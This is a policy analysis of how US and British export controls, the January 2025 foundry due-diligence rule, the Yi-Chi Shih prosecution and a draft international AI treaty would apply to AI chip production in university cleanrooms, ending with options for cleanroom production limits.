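According to the University of Minnesota's *Export Controls*, a student on a visa counts as foreign, but US citizens, permanent residents and people with asylum or similar protection do not. BIS goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so it would treat an engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen as Canadian.

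Operating a listed machine is usually not a deemed export. A user who loads a wafer and runs a recipe learns very little about how the manufacturer designed or built the machine. LBNL says that foreign nationals doing fundamental research generally need no licence to use such equipment. One exception is proprietary information from the manufacturer that is itself on the control list. Sharing a confidential service manual may therefore need a licence even when operating the machine does not.

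The legal definition of "use" makes the exception narrower than it sounds. HEECA's *Using US-Derived Research Equipment in the UK* (2022), guidance from a British association of university export-control staff, lists six elements of "use": operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing. Where an entry controls "use" technology as a whole, the control applies only when a person receives information covering all six. A few entries, mostly for military and space equipment, control a single element.

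Ordinary cleanroom users are trained to operate the machines and perhaps to do some basic maintenance. The facility's own technicians are exposed to more technical information, because they install the machines, take them apart and may have the manufacturer's confidential documents. A university could therefore have more reason to check a foreign technician's access than a foreign student's.

Many entries on the EAR control list don't cover "use" technology. The University of Minnesota says that controlled technology under the EAR is mostly know-how about designing, making or rebuilding a listed product, and that instructions for operating or repairing one rarely qualify. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover weapons, are stricter and also control operating and maintenance information. Sandia makes its radiation-hardened chips under those rules, but few campus cleanrooms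 handle anything similar.

### The fundamental research exclusion

Much of what people learn in a university cleanroom is outside the EAR. Section 734.8 of the regulations excludes technology and software that come out of fundamental research and are "intended to be published". Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, a large part of academic research qualifies, and a paper need not be accepted by a journal to count.

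Researchers lose the exclusion if they agree to keep their results secret or give a sponsor the power to block publication. They can still let a sponsor check a draft for its own confidential information, or briefly delay a paper to protect a patent. If a restriction they accepted later expires, their results can qualify again.

LBNL's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* says that a project also can't qualify for the exclusion if it has accepted citizenship-based restrictions on the research team, and the University of Minnesota applies the same test. Under the regulation, a government-funded project with such restrictions can still qualify if the researchers have complied with them and are free to publish.

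Information that loses the exclusion becomes subject to the EAR, but not every foreign colleague then needs a licence to receive it. Someone has to check whether the information is on the control list and whether sharing it with someone from the colleague's country requires a licence.

Even when research is fully open, the exclusion doesn't cover controlled information that a company gives researchers for the work, and it never covers physical objects. A professor may be free to publish complete instructions for making a chip but still need a licence to send the chip abroad.

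Universities rely heavily on the exclusion because working under export controls is awkward. LBNL follows the University of California's policy against discrimination, so it generally can't accept equipment or documents that people of some nationalities would be barred from using. The University of Minnesota can make exceptions for "compelling reasons", but the project then needs a written plan to keep the controlled information separate and secure.

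To oversee AI chip work, a university could probably require a short declaration of what a chip is and how many wafers the user plans to make and still keep the exclusion, because the declaration limits neither publication nor participation. The university could lose the exclusion if it banned foreign nationals from AI-chip projects or let a private sponsor stop publication, even if the sponsor used that power only for safety.

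The exclusion also gives chip-makers a reason to publish. Stanford's 11-page process document is freely available, so foreign cleanrooms can use it, whereas sharing a confidential version with them might be illegal. The exclusion is sensible for university science, but a regulator who wanted to slow the spread of chip-making skills could not use the law to restrict the most widely available ones.

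### A doctoral student, a start-up and a visitor

Suppose a Chinese doctoral student at a US university is building a new kind of memory cell for AI chips and plans to publish everything. The student normally needs no licence to use the electron-beam writer, discuss results with the group or present them at a conference, even though the cells might one day go into an AI accelerator.

The student would need to be more careful with confidential design documents for the writer, or with a foundry's unpublished process information. The student might also need a licence to take a finished chip home, although most experimental memory cells would probably not be on the list. According to the University of Minnesota, even students from embargoed countries can study and work in the laboratory if they have visas. But if such a student returned to Iran, the laboratory could not accept a sample from there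 for analysis.

A start-up in the same cleanroom has less freedom. Suppose it is designing a high-power microwave chip for radar and employs a Chinese engineer on a work visa. The exclusion doesn't apply because the company plans to keep the design secret rather than publish it. If the chip meets the limits on the control list, the company would probably need a licence before it showed the engineer how to design or make it. The engineer could still do other work while the company waited.

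Whether the start-up needs a licence depends on the product and the employee. It would be unlikely to need one for a simple motor controller, and an engineer with US permanent residence would not count as a foreign person. The start-up is responsible for the information it gives its own employee, and the university is responsible for anything its staff release, such as a toolmaker's confidential recipe. Companies that sponsor engineers for H-1B visas must also certify on the visa form whether they need an export licence.

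Suppose the visitor works for an organisation on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. For many of these organisations, the licence requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods. The visitor could attend a public lecture and read published papers, because the EAR do not cover either. But taking home even a cheap sensor for the employer could require a licence, and HEECA says BIS would deny most such applications.

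It is less clear whether such a visitor could simply operate a machine. HEECA advises British universities that a prohibited user needs a licence to use US equipment, whatever its classification. An American facility would probably turn the visitor away rather than work out which activities were legal.

Screening for such visitors depends on knowing who employs them. LBNL uses commercial software to search for names on the government's lists. A subsidiary whose name differs from its listed parent's might pass, and for now the controls might not apply to it. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending the controls to certain affiliates of listed organisations, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends it until 10 January 2027.

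### A chip that stays at home

All of these cases involve a foreign person or organisation. If a US citizen or permanent resident designs an AI chip, makes it at a US university and keeps it in the country, no one has exported anything. The EAR wouldn't require a licence even if the chip were faster than an H100 and could run any program its owner liked.

The number of chips doesn't matter either. Someone could make ten thousand and sell them to other Americans without a licence, as long as the seller did not know that a buyer planned to send them abroad. What the owner did with the chips could still break other laws.

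BIS recently extended its rules to cover remote use of chips, but the extension has the same limit. BIS (2026) announced a rule in November to stop foreign companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies computing equal to more than about 760 H100s to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered, not on what the AI system does.

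Export records would be a poor substitute for a register of chips because they can show that a university sent a device to Singapore, but not how many devices it made or what it did with the rest. This is the largest gap in existing law for an overseer worried about unsanctioned chips, and better enforcement would not close it.

### The foundry rule of January 2025

One BIS rule deals much more directly with chip production. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025), BIS was concerned that some designers had lied to foundries about how powerful their chips were and who would use them. A foundry prints whatever pattern it receives, so it may not know that a supposedly ordinary processor is an AI accelerator for a banned customer.

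Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), when a foundry or packaging company wants to export an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that it is a powerful AI chip for data centres unless the exporter shows otherwise. A chip is "advanced" if its manufacturer used a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a finer one, or transistors that are not flat. Powerful AI chips for data centres need a licence for China and certain other countries, and in November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster.

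A company can overcome the presumption by showing, for example, that BIS has approved the designer or that an approved packaging company has checked the chip. Designers not yet approved can have a temporary "authorised" status. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* says this status brings extra checks and quarterly reports. As first issued, the rule also let companies overcome the presumption for some packaged chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors, well under half the number in an H100.

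For a while it was unclear whether the Foundry Due Diligence Rule still applied. BIS had issued it in the same week as the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the two as working together. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China later wrote to BIS that the announcement had created doubt about whether foundries such as TSMC still had to investigate unapproved designers outside China.

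The foundry rule is in force. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), issued in April, gave designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption and formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

#### Does it reach a university?

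The definition of a "front-end fabricator" doesn't exclude universities. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* quotes it as a manufacturer of chips "designed by another party". The student club at Illinois Chicago would make such chips if it ran its planned CMOS shuttle. A researcher who makes only their own design in a shared cleanroom would fit the definition less easily.

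In practice, the other conditions exclude nearly all university lines, whose published processes are far coarser than 14 nanometres. The presumption also applies only when someone exports a chip, sends it from one foreign country to another or transfers it within a foreign country, so the Illinois club could give chips to its partners in Maryland without triggering it.

Researchers often make transistors with raised fins or other non-flat shapes, and these could meet the second half of the definition even at sizes much larger than 14 nanometres. A university that used such transistors in a logic chip for an outside designer and then sent the chip abroad might need advice, even if the chip had very little computing power.

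Albany NanoTech is a more realistic case because it has worked at 5 to 7 nanometres and has foreign partners. If it made a logic chip to a Japanese company's design and shipped it to Japan, the presumption would probably apply, but such chips do not currently appear to need a licence for Japan. The light-based chips it makes for Xanadu are not logic chips of this kind.

The rule is more likely to affect universities as chip designers. Occamy, a university accelerator, was made on a foundry's 12-nanometre process. To send a similar chip today to academic designers in a country on the licence list, a foundry would have to establish that the designers qualified or overcome the presumption another way. The chip would then be checked more closely than a university cleanroom checks its own users, but only to decide whether it could be exported.

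### Helping chip-makers abroad

Another set of controls applies to people rather than goods. Since October 2022, US citizens, permanent residents and companies have needed a licence for certain work that supports advanced chip-making in China and other restricted countries, even if the work involves no American products or tools. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the October 2022 controls. LBNL's list of questions for staff to ask when screening a project includes chip manufacturing in China.

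These controls can apply to university staff even when the university is not involved in the work. A professor who spent the summer helping a Chinese factory with a 7-nanometre process could need a licence, as could a cleanroom engineer who arranged servicing for the factory's machines.

The controls on work at advanced factories in China don't cover ordinary activity in a US cleanroom, such as teaching a Chinese student to use an etcher in California. The rules on deemed exports already deal with any controlled information the student receives. A collaboration with Shanghai Jiao Tong University would deserve a careful review, but the CMOS process the university advertises is much too old to count as advanced. The controls also don't apply to an American who helps make AI chips in the United States.

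### The case of Yi-Chi Shih

In 2019, a jury convicted Yi-Chi Shih, an electrical engineering professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, of illegally exporting chips to China. The chips amplify microwave signals and can be used in missiles, fighter jets and radar. According to the Justice Department's *Electrical Engineer Sentenced to More Than Five Years in Prison*, they were intended for AVIC 607, a Chinese state-owned company.

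*United States v. Shih* (Hurwitz, 2023) concerned a commercial foundry, not a university cleanroom. Cree, an American company, made the chips after Shih's associate Kiet Mai posed as a domestic customer. Mai gave his login for Cree's design website to Shih, who shared it with colleagues in China. They designed the chips and simulated their performance. Cree shipped four wafers to Mai's company in December 2013, and the chips went to China in early 2014.

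Cree asked the right questions in its export questionnaire, which covered the customer, the chip's performance and whether the product would leave the country. Shih filled it in under Mai's name, wrote that the chips were not subject to export controls and answered "N/A" to the question about shipping abroad.

But the form also listed a frequency of up to 18 gigahertz and a power of up to 10 watts. At the time, the control list covered such chips if they produced more than 1 watt between 6.8 and 16 gigahertz, or more than 0.8 watts between 16 and 31.8 gigahertz, over a wide enough band. Based on those figures alone, the chips might have needed a licence for export to China. Cree could still legally make them for an American customer who kept them in the United States.

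Shih faced 18 counts, including conspiracy, exporting controlled chips without a licence, mail and wire fraud, money laundering and tax offences. His main export violation was failing to get a licence before the chips left the United States. He and his associates also failed to file the electronic information that the government requires for such exports.

The jury convicted Shih on every count, but the trial judge overturned the verdict on the licence charge. The list covered chips "rated for operation" at certain levels, and the judge took this to mean chips that someone had tested before export. The appeals court disagreed in 2023, holding that "rated" meant designed to operate at those levels. If only tested chips counted, it reasoned, anyone could design a controlled chip, simulate it, export it freely and test it abroad.

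That ruling matters to cleanrooms because their users make many prototypes, and even an untested prototype can be a controlled export if its design meets the limits. Shih argued that research models were protected under the trial judge's reading, but the appeals court pointed instead to the exclusion for fundamental research, which covers only information.

Shih also tried to rely on that exclusion. The court held that the jury could reasonably treat the chips as commodities, because witnesses had described practical uses for them and Shih's business plans included a specific customer. Making the wafers at a university would not have exempted them.

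In 2021, the trial court sentenced Shih to 63 months in prison, fined him $300,000 and ordered him to pay $362,698 in restitution to the tax authorities. After the appeals court restored the licence conviction, the trial court increased the prison term to 85 months, and the appeals court upheld that sentence in October 2024. Mai pleaded guilty to smuggling and received 18 months' probation and a $5,000 fine. BIS's *Order Denying Export Privileges* also bars Shih from taking part in exports.

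Cree's questionnaire didn't stop Shih, and a short declaration may not stop a determined cleanroom user either. But prosecutors could show the jury the false answers on it, and the appeals court cited them as evidence of an intent to defraud. A university that never asks what a chip is for would leave investigators with less evidence.

The MOSIS 2.0 cleanrooms, including UCLA's, are strongest in the materials used for high-power microwave devices. A university could much more realistically make a few wafers of these devices than an AI accelerator, so export law may be best suited to the chips that these facilities are good at making.

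### American equipment in British universities

US export rules can still apply to a machine after it has left the United States. If a British university buys an American etcher, sending it to another country is a "re-export", and releasing controlled information about it to someone who is neither British nor American can be a "deemed re-export". BIS can therefore restrict what a technician at the university tells a Chinese student there.

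HEECA's advice, last updated in June 2022, is that normal academic use of such equipment is mostly unrestricted. Operating a machine, or learning to, does not by itself meet the legal definition of "use". Academics may also maintain and repair equipment, but they rarely do all six activities in the definition. British universities and LBNL reach much the same conclusion about everyday access.

British universities have to screen people and projects even for EAR99 equipment. HEECA's list of cases that need a licence includes users from North Korea, people or organisations on US restricted lists, military intelligence research, and research on missiles or chemical and biological weapons. An ordinary student from Iran or Cuba would not need a licence just to receive EAR99 technology, but might need one for more sensitive information.

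Some foreign-made machines are outside the US rules because their American content is below a set share of their value. That exemption has exceptions, and BIS has since extended its control over some chip-making equipment made abroad with US technology. HEECA's guidance is older than the chip controls of October 2022, so a university with advanced lithography tools would need to check the current rules. It would also have to follow British export law.

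Britain has the same gap as the United States. A British researcher with no connection to a restricted organisation or project could use an American etcher to make an AI chip and keep it in Britain, and HEECA's checks would give the university no reason to object.

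## A draft treaty on chip production and where a cleanroom would fall

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has drafted a treaty that would cover even chips that never leave the country where they are made. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Members would ban the largest training runs, track AI chips from the factory to the data centre and restrict some research.

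No government has adopted the draft. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not exist yet. They call their numbers guesses and leave many details to unwritten annexes. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy. A technical body would coordinate monitoring and maintain the definitions, and either country could veto its decisions.

The articles are specific enough to test on three kinds of facility: a teaching line that makes 2-micrometre transistors, like Rochester's; a campus laboratory that has an electron-beam writer but no complete process for making chips with fine features; and a research line for 300-millimetre wafers, like Albany's.

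### The 28-nanometre line

Scher and colleagues define "advanced" chips as those made on a 28-nanometre or finer process. Their definition of AI chips covers advanced chips designed mainly for AI, and possibly others that could be repurposed for it.

The teaching line is clearly outside this definition. The campus laboratory is harder to place, because a process node names a whole generation of manufacturing and the laboratory has no such process, but its electron-beam writer can draw lines narrower than the finest in an H100. Many universities would count as making advanced chips if the annexes went by line width, but hardly any would if the annexes required a complete process. Someone would also have to decide which silicon generation a nanotube chip belongs to.

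Albany's work at 5 to 7 nanometres is well inside the definition of advanced chips, but the 65-nanometre process it once offered is outside. Since AI chips are a subset of advanced chips, accelerators made at 65 nanometres would not legally be AI chips, no matter how many Albany made. Scher and colleagues probably didn't intend this, because their commentary calls for monitoring any large cluster that could train or run AI.

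The draft treaty would not cover simple controllers, both because they don't need a fine process and because they aren't designed for AI. That exclusion is reasonable in a treaty about large training runs, but the coverage would be too narrow for Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, in which one substitute controller might defeat a machine's safety check.

### Monitoring production and equipment

Under Article VI, the technical body would coordinate monitoring of plants "producing or potentially producing AI chips". Inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. Plants they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Council could also cap total production.

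The word "potentially" matters most for the campus laboratory. The laboratory could in principle make a small AI circuit with very fine features, and Article VI sets no minimum quantity. But its electron-beam writer would take weeks to pattern a single H100-sized die, and the die would almost certainly fail. A sensible inspector would leave the laboratory alone, though the text doesn't guarantee this.

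Albany would almost certainly need monitoring, because IBM already develops AI hardware there. Its failed chips could add a lot of work, because Article V counts broken AI chips as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction. At the yield estimated earlier, only about one H100-sized die on each wafer would work. The draft doesn't specify whether a die that never worked is a broken chip or scrap.

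The equipment rules could affect more universities. They cover machines used to make, test or package AI chips, including lithography, deposition and etching tools. Members could normally sell each other finished AI chips, but the whole Council would have to agree to a sale of this equipment. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing new ones. A country could join the treaty, build up its factories and then leave.

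If the annex listed machines by model, a university might need approval from both Washington and Beijing to buy an etcher. If it covered only machines already in use at AI chip plants, the university could buy a new etcher without approval but might need approval to accept a used one from such a plant. Equipment for other advanced chips could move freely between members.

### Declaring computers

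Members would have to declare every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. They would have 120 days to locate these clusters and move them into monitored facilities, and would then update the register at least every 90 days.

This clause is much more likely to affect a university's computing centre than its cleanroom. Three ordinary servers in the same building, with eight H100s each, would exceed the limit. At Rochester's old rate, the teaching line would need more than 200 years to match 16 H100s.

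Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because of how long training would take. With efficient use, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations, the level at which training requires approval, and two years to reach 10²⁴, the level at which the treaty bans it. A single H100-equivalent from a cleanroom would take 16 times as long, or about four months to reach the first level and 32 years to reach the second. The treaty can therefore still work even if a few accelerators are homemade, at least with current training methods.

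### The research clause

Article VIII restricts "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components" and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, with no allowance for small quantities. Scher and colleagues don't define "AI-relevant", so the 28-nanometre line may not apply. A university could break this research clause with one experimental wafer, even though it could make thousands of older chips without triggering the production clause.

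They give two reasons for including hardware research. More efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a secret data centre easier to hide. A new way of making chips could also bypass the factories that inspectors watch. MIT's nanotube process, which needs no ion implanter, is an early example of the second. Its features are far too coarse to threaten the treaty now, but a regulator would have to consider how the process might develop.

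The clause applies only to research that would "materially advance" progress towards superintelligence or undermine verification. Most work on sensors and lasers would fall outside it, as would teaching students to make 1980s CMOS. The technical body would divide restricted research into "controlled" work, which could continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" work, which members could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish.

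That would be a sharp change for American universities. Export controls don't apply to much of their research because they intend to publish it, but under Article VIII publication could itself be a violation. NSF hopes its planned successor to NNCI will support energy-efficient circuits, including AI hardware, and some of that work might become controlled or prohibited. The clause could also stop much of Albany's main business, since companies go there to develop better manufacturing processes.

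| Provision | Teaching line, 2 µm | Campus laboratory with an electron-beam writer | Research line, 300 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28-nanometre definition | Outside | Unclear | Inside for its finest processes |
| Production monitoring | Very unlikely | Unlikely, but possible on a strict reading | Almost certain |
| Approval for equipment | Depends on the annex | Depends on the annex | Very likely |
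| Research restrictions | Rarely | Likely for work on AI hardware | Likely for much of its work |
| Declaring computer clusters | Only for large computers on campus | Only for large computers on campus | Only for large computers on site |

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Regulators can rarely tell from early work on a new transistor whether it will matter. Researchers built a one-instruction nanotube computer in 2013, and by late 2025 the most advanced nanotube chips were still prototypes. Banning such work in 2013 would have blocked a lot of useful science and prevented no dangerous chips so far. But if regulators wait until a process clearly works, its instructions may already be public. Regulators therefore have good reason to monitor most of this research and prohibit very little of it.

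Each treaty member would also have an agency that kept in touch with people working in fields close to the restricted research, and American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do that research. For chip-making, Scher and colleagues suggest that monitoring companies would be cheaper than monitoring individuals, because the main hardware firms employ about a million people. A list of companies would miss universities, but an agency could easily start looking for university researchers in a cleanroom's register of trained users.

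The definition of restricted research could also change quickly. In an urgent case, the head of the technical body could change it immediately, and the change could last up to 30 days without the Council's approval. A doctoral student's legal project might become illegal partway through.

### Why secret production looks difficult

The treaty relies on few places being able to make AI chips. Scher and colleagues write that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips for AI, mostly on a generation of processes that perhaps two or three plants can run. Only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China is developing its own supply chain but still think monitoring is feasible.

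In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge AI chips. They expect tracking the plants' output and critical machines could prevent secret production for years.

This argument is convincing for chips like the H100, because a university would need lithography, memory and packaging from suppliers that inspectors could watch. It is less convincing for accelerators made on older processes. A 65-nanometre chip doesn't need extreme-ultraviolet lithography, and many more plants could make one. Older processes therefore offer a way around the bottleneck, though a costly one, because the builder would need more chips and much more electricity.

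A new manufacturing method could remove the bottleneck by producing AI chips without today's enormous factories. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that governments would struggle to regain control once such production had spread. But Barnett calls such a method speculative and unlikely in the near term, because chip-making is among the most complex industrial processes and new methods have historically taken decades to mature.

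The slow progress of nanotubes fits that history. But that history reflects the work of human engineers, and Scher and Thiergart warn that very capable AI might find new production methods faster. University cleanrooms would be natural places to test such methods, so they may matter more to a treaty as sources of new processes than as sources of chips.

### Finding a hidden project in a public building

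*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) considers three ways to make AI chips secretly. A declared plant could under-report its output or hide extra machines, or someone could build an undeclared plant. Baker suggests finding undeclared plants by using satellites and other intelligence to look for construction, monitoring what suppliers sell, and inspecting suspicious sites at short notice.

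A shared cleanroom doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. The building is public and the university advertises its machines, but nobody has declared it as an AI chip plant. Satellite images would add nothing, and suppliers' records would show purchases of wafers and etchers, which universities make for many ordinary reasons. An inspection would be more useful, because inspectors could examine tool logs, unfinished wafers and circuit layouts.

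For declared plants, Baker also suggests fitting meters to the machines and checking everything that leaves through the gates. Metering would be fairly easy at shared facilities, which already log machine time. Gate checks would be much harder on a campus, where a user can carry a wafer home in a small box.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that hidden computers would be the first serious problem for controls as dangerous AI came to need less computing power. Satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary-looking air conditioning. Secret chip factories can't make frontier AI chips today. Even if smaller factories could do so later, Koopmanschap and Barten expect these to be larger and easier to find than the computers they supplied.

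That comparison assumes that someone builds a secret factory. In a shared cleanroom, the secret work would be one project among a hundred legitimate ones, and the size of the building would not reveal it. Their review of eight proposals also suggests that chip plants get uneven attention. Six include tracking chip production, but only three include inspections of the plants and two include export controls on their equipment.

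Chip plants are also easier to shut down than a cleanroom. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) outline a worldwide pause on making new AI chips. They rate the technology for spotting new factories and confirming shutdowns as ready, but say that equipment controls and inspections of working factories need more development. A rival could check from satellite images or electricity use that a factory had stopped. A cleanroom that stopped making AI chips but kept making sensors would look the same from outside. Restricting silicon wafers, which they mention as one possible control, would hurt nearly every user of the cleanroom.

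#### Random checks and tips

Inspectors can catch large violations by random sampling. Baker assumes that a serious violation would require 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips for a year. Even if the world had 2.5 billion AI chips, checking between 58,000 and 580,000 of them at random each year would give a 90% chance of finding at least one involved in the violation.

Sampling works badly when the violator is a single small facility. If one of NNCI's 71 facilities hosted a forbidden project, inspectors would have to visit 64 of them for a 90% chance of reaching the right one, and they might still miss the project once there. The draft allows a total of at most 20 challenge inspections (visits at short notice to suspicious sites) per country each year, across chip plants, data centres and all other sites.

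Inspectors would therefore depend on tips. Baker examined four countries where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated undeclared nuclear facilities. In three of them, the investigations began mainly because of information from intelligence agencies. In a cleanroom, the best informants would probably be the staff and other users, who notice when someone occupies an etcher every night. The draft would protect them from retaliation and override any confidentiality agreement that stopped them reporting a violation.

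Once the Council agreed to a challenge inspection, the country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Until then, officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. A user could still destroy notes in that time, but would need help from staff to alter the facility's tool logs and invoices.

### How chemical and nuclear treaties treat laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an explicit exemption for small laboratories. Its most restricted chemicals, which include sarin and mustard gas, have a few legitimate uses in research and medicine. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of them a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes does not have to declare the work or accept routine inspections. The exemption does not cover "protective" work, such as testing gas masks.

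A facility that makes more than 100 grams needs its government's approval, is subject to declarations and inspections, and may make no more than 10 kilograms a year for these civilian purposes. Each country may hold no more than one tonne in total for all permitted purposes, so it can't build up a large stock by dividing the work among many laboratories. For chemical plants more generally, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that inspections vary with how dangerous the chemicals are.

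Nuclear safeguards are stricter about research. According to Baker, the IAEA originally inspected only research reactors and later expanded to other nuclear facilities. Being at a university doesn't exempt a reactor. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a country can ask to exempt small amounts of nuclear material, but the limit for plutonium and enriched uranium together is roughly one kilogram for the whole country. The IAEA also pays extra attention to research reactors with more than 25 megawatts of thermal power, because they could make about one bomb's worth of plutonium in a year.

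Iraq shows why research reactors matter. It had no nuclear power stations, but in 1990 its government planned to divert uranium from a research reactor under IAEA safeguards. Baker reports that Iraq abandoned the plan after bombing happened to destroy other equipment it needed. Inspectors had also missed secret Iraqi facilities, because the system at the time concentrated on declared ones. Countries later agreed on stronger inspections, and those that accepted them also had to report small quantities of nuclear material that were previously exempt.

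These precedents suggest that a chip treaty should exempt small amounts of production rather than universities. Both systems can use fixed weight limits because a gram of sarin or plutonium is equally dangerous wherever it is, but a chip becomes more dangerous as AI software improves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a chip limit would have to fall by a factor of 27 over three years to keep the risk the same. Barnett cites estimates of up to 60-fold a year, which would make almost any fixed limit obsolete within months.

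### What a limit for cleanrooms would measure

A limit on the process node would be the simplest to check, but it would not restrict quantity. Under the 28-nanometre threshold, Albany could make any number of 65-nanometre accelerators. The limit would also need a separate test for electron-beam work and new materials.

Wafers are easier to count from the records that cleanrooms already keep. But 500 wafers from a 2-micrometre line would provide only about a thousandth of an H100-equivalent, if storage and control took up the same share of each chip as in an H100, while 500 300-millimetre wafers at 65 nanometres would provide about 145 H100-equivalents. So a wafer limit strict enough for Albany would stop ordinary teaching at Rochester.

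Area could mean the area of finished silicon or the size of the cleanroom. Measuring silicon area would account for differences in wafer size but not in transistor density. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a plant's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. That works for a factory that makes one kind of product. In a shared cleanroom, most of the floor and machine time is used for other work, so the estimate would be far too high.

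Computing capacity is closest to what the treaty is meant to control, because it combines the complexity of the chips with their number. By the earlier estimates, Albany and Lincoln Laboratory would reach a limit of one H100-equivalent a year within a few dozen wafers, while Sandia would need more than a year's output at its old rate. No university line with a published process would come close to that limit with a general-purpose design like the H100's.

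Someone would still have to work out each design's capacity. For an ordinary digital chip, an inspector could multiply the number of arithmetic circuits by the clock speed and the number of working chips. The draft's formula also uses the number of bits in each multiplication, which has no obvious value for an analogue chip. Users would also have to declare their designs.

A practical rule could use more than one measure. It could exempt lines at 2 micrometres or coarser without any paperwork, since even 4-bit chips with no room for storage or control would take about 1,500 wafers to match one H100. Users of finer lines would make the short declaration suggested earlier, and the facility would accept inspections if it expected to exceed one H100-equivalent a year. Inspectors would visit Albany regularly and the campus laboratory rarely.

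The rule would also need a limit on the national total, like the one for chemical weapons. If each of NNCI's 71 facilities made just under one H100-equivalent, the chips together would have more than four times the capacity that the draft allows in an undeclared cluster. The owner would have to declare the chips after connecting them, but inspectors would have no warning before then.

None of this would help with substitute controllers. The 171,000 simple processors that Rochester might make in a very good year would together have about a fiftieth of the computing capacity of one H100, even if engineers had designed them for AI arithmetic. A government worried about controllers would have to count chips rather than computing capacity.
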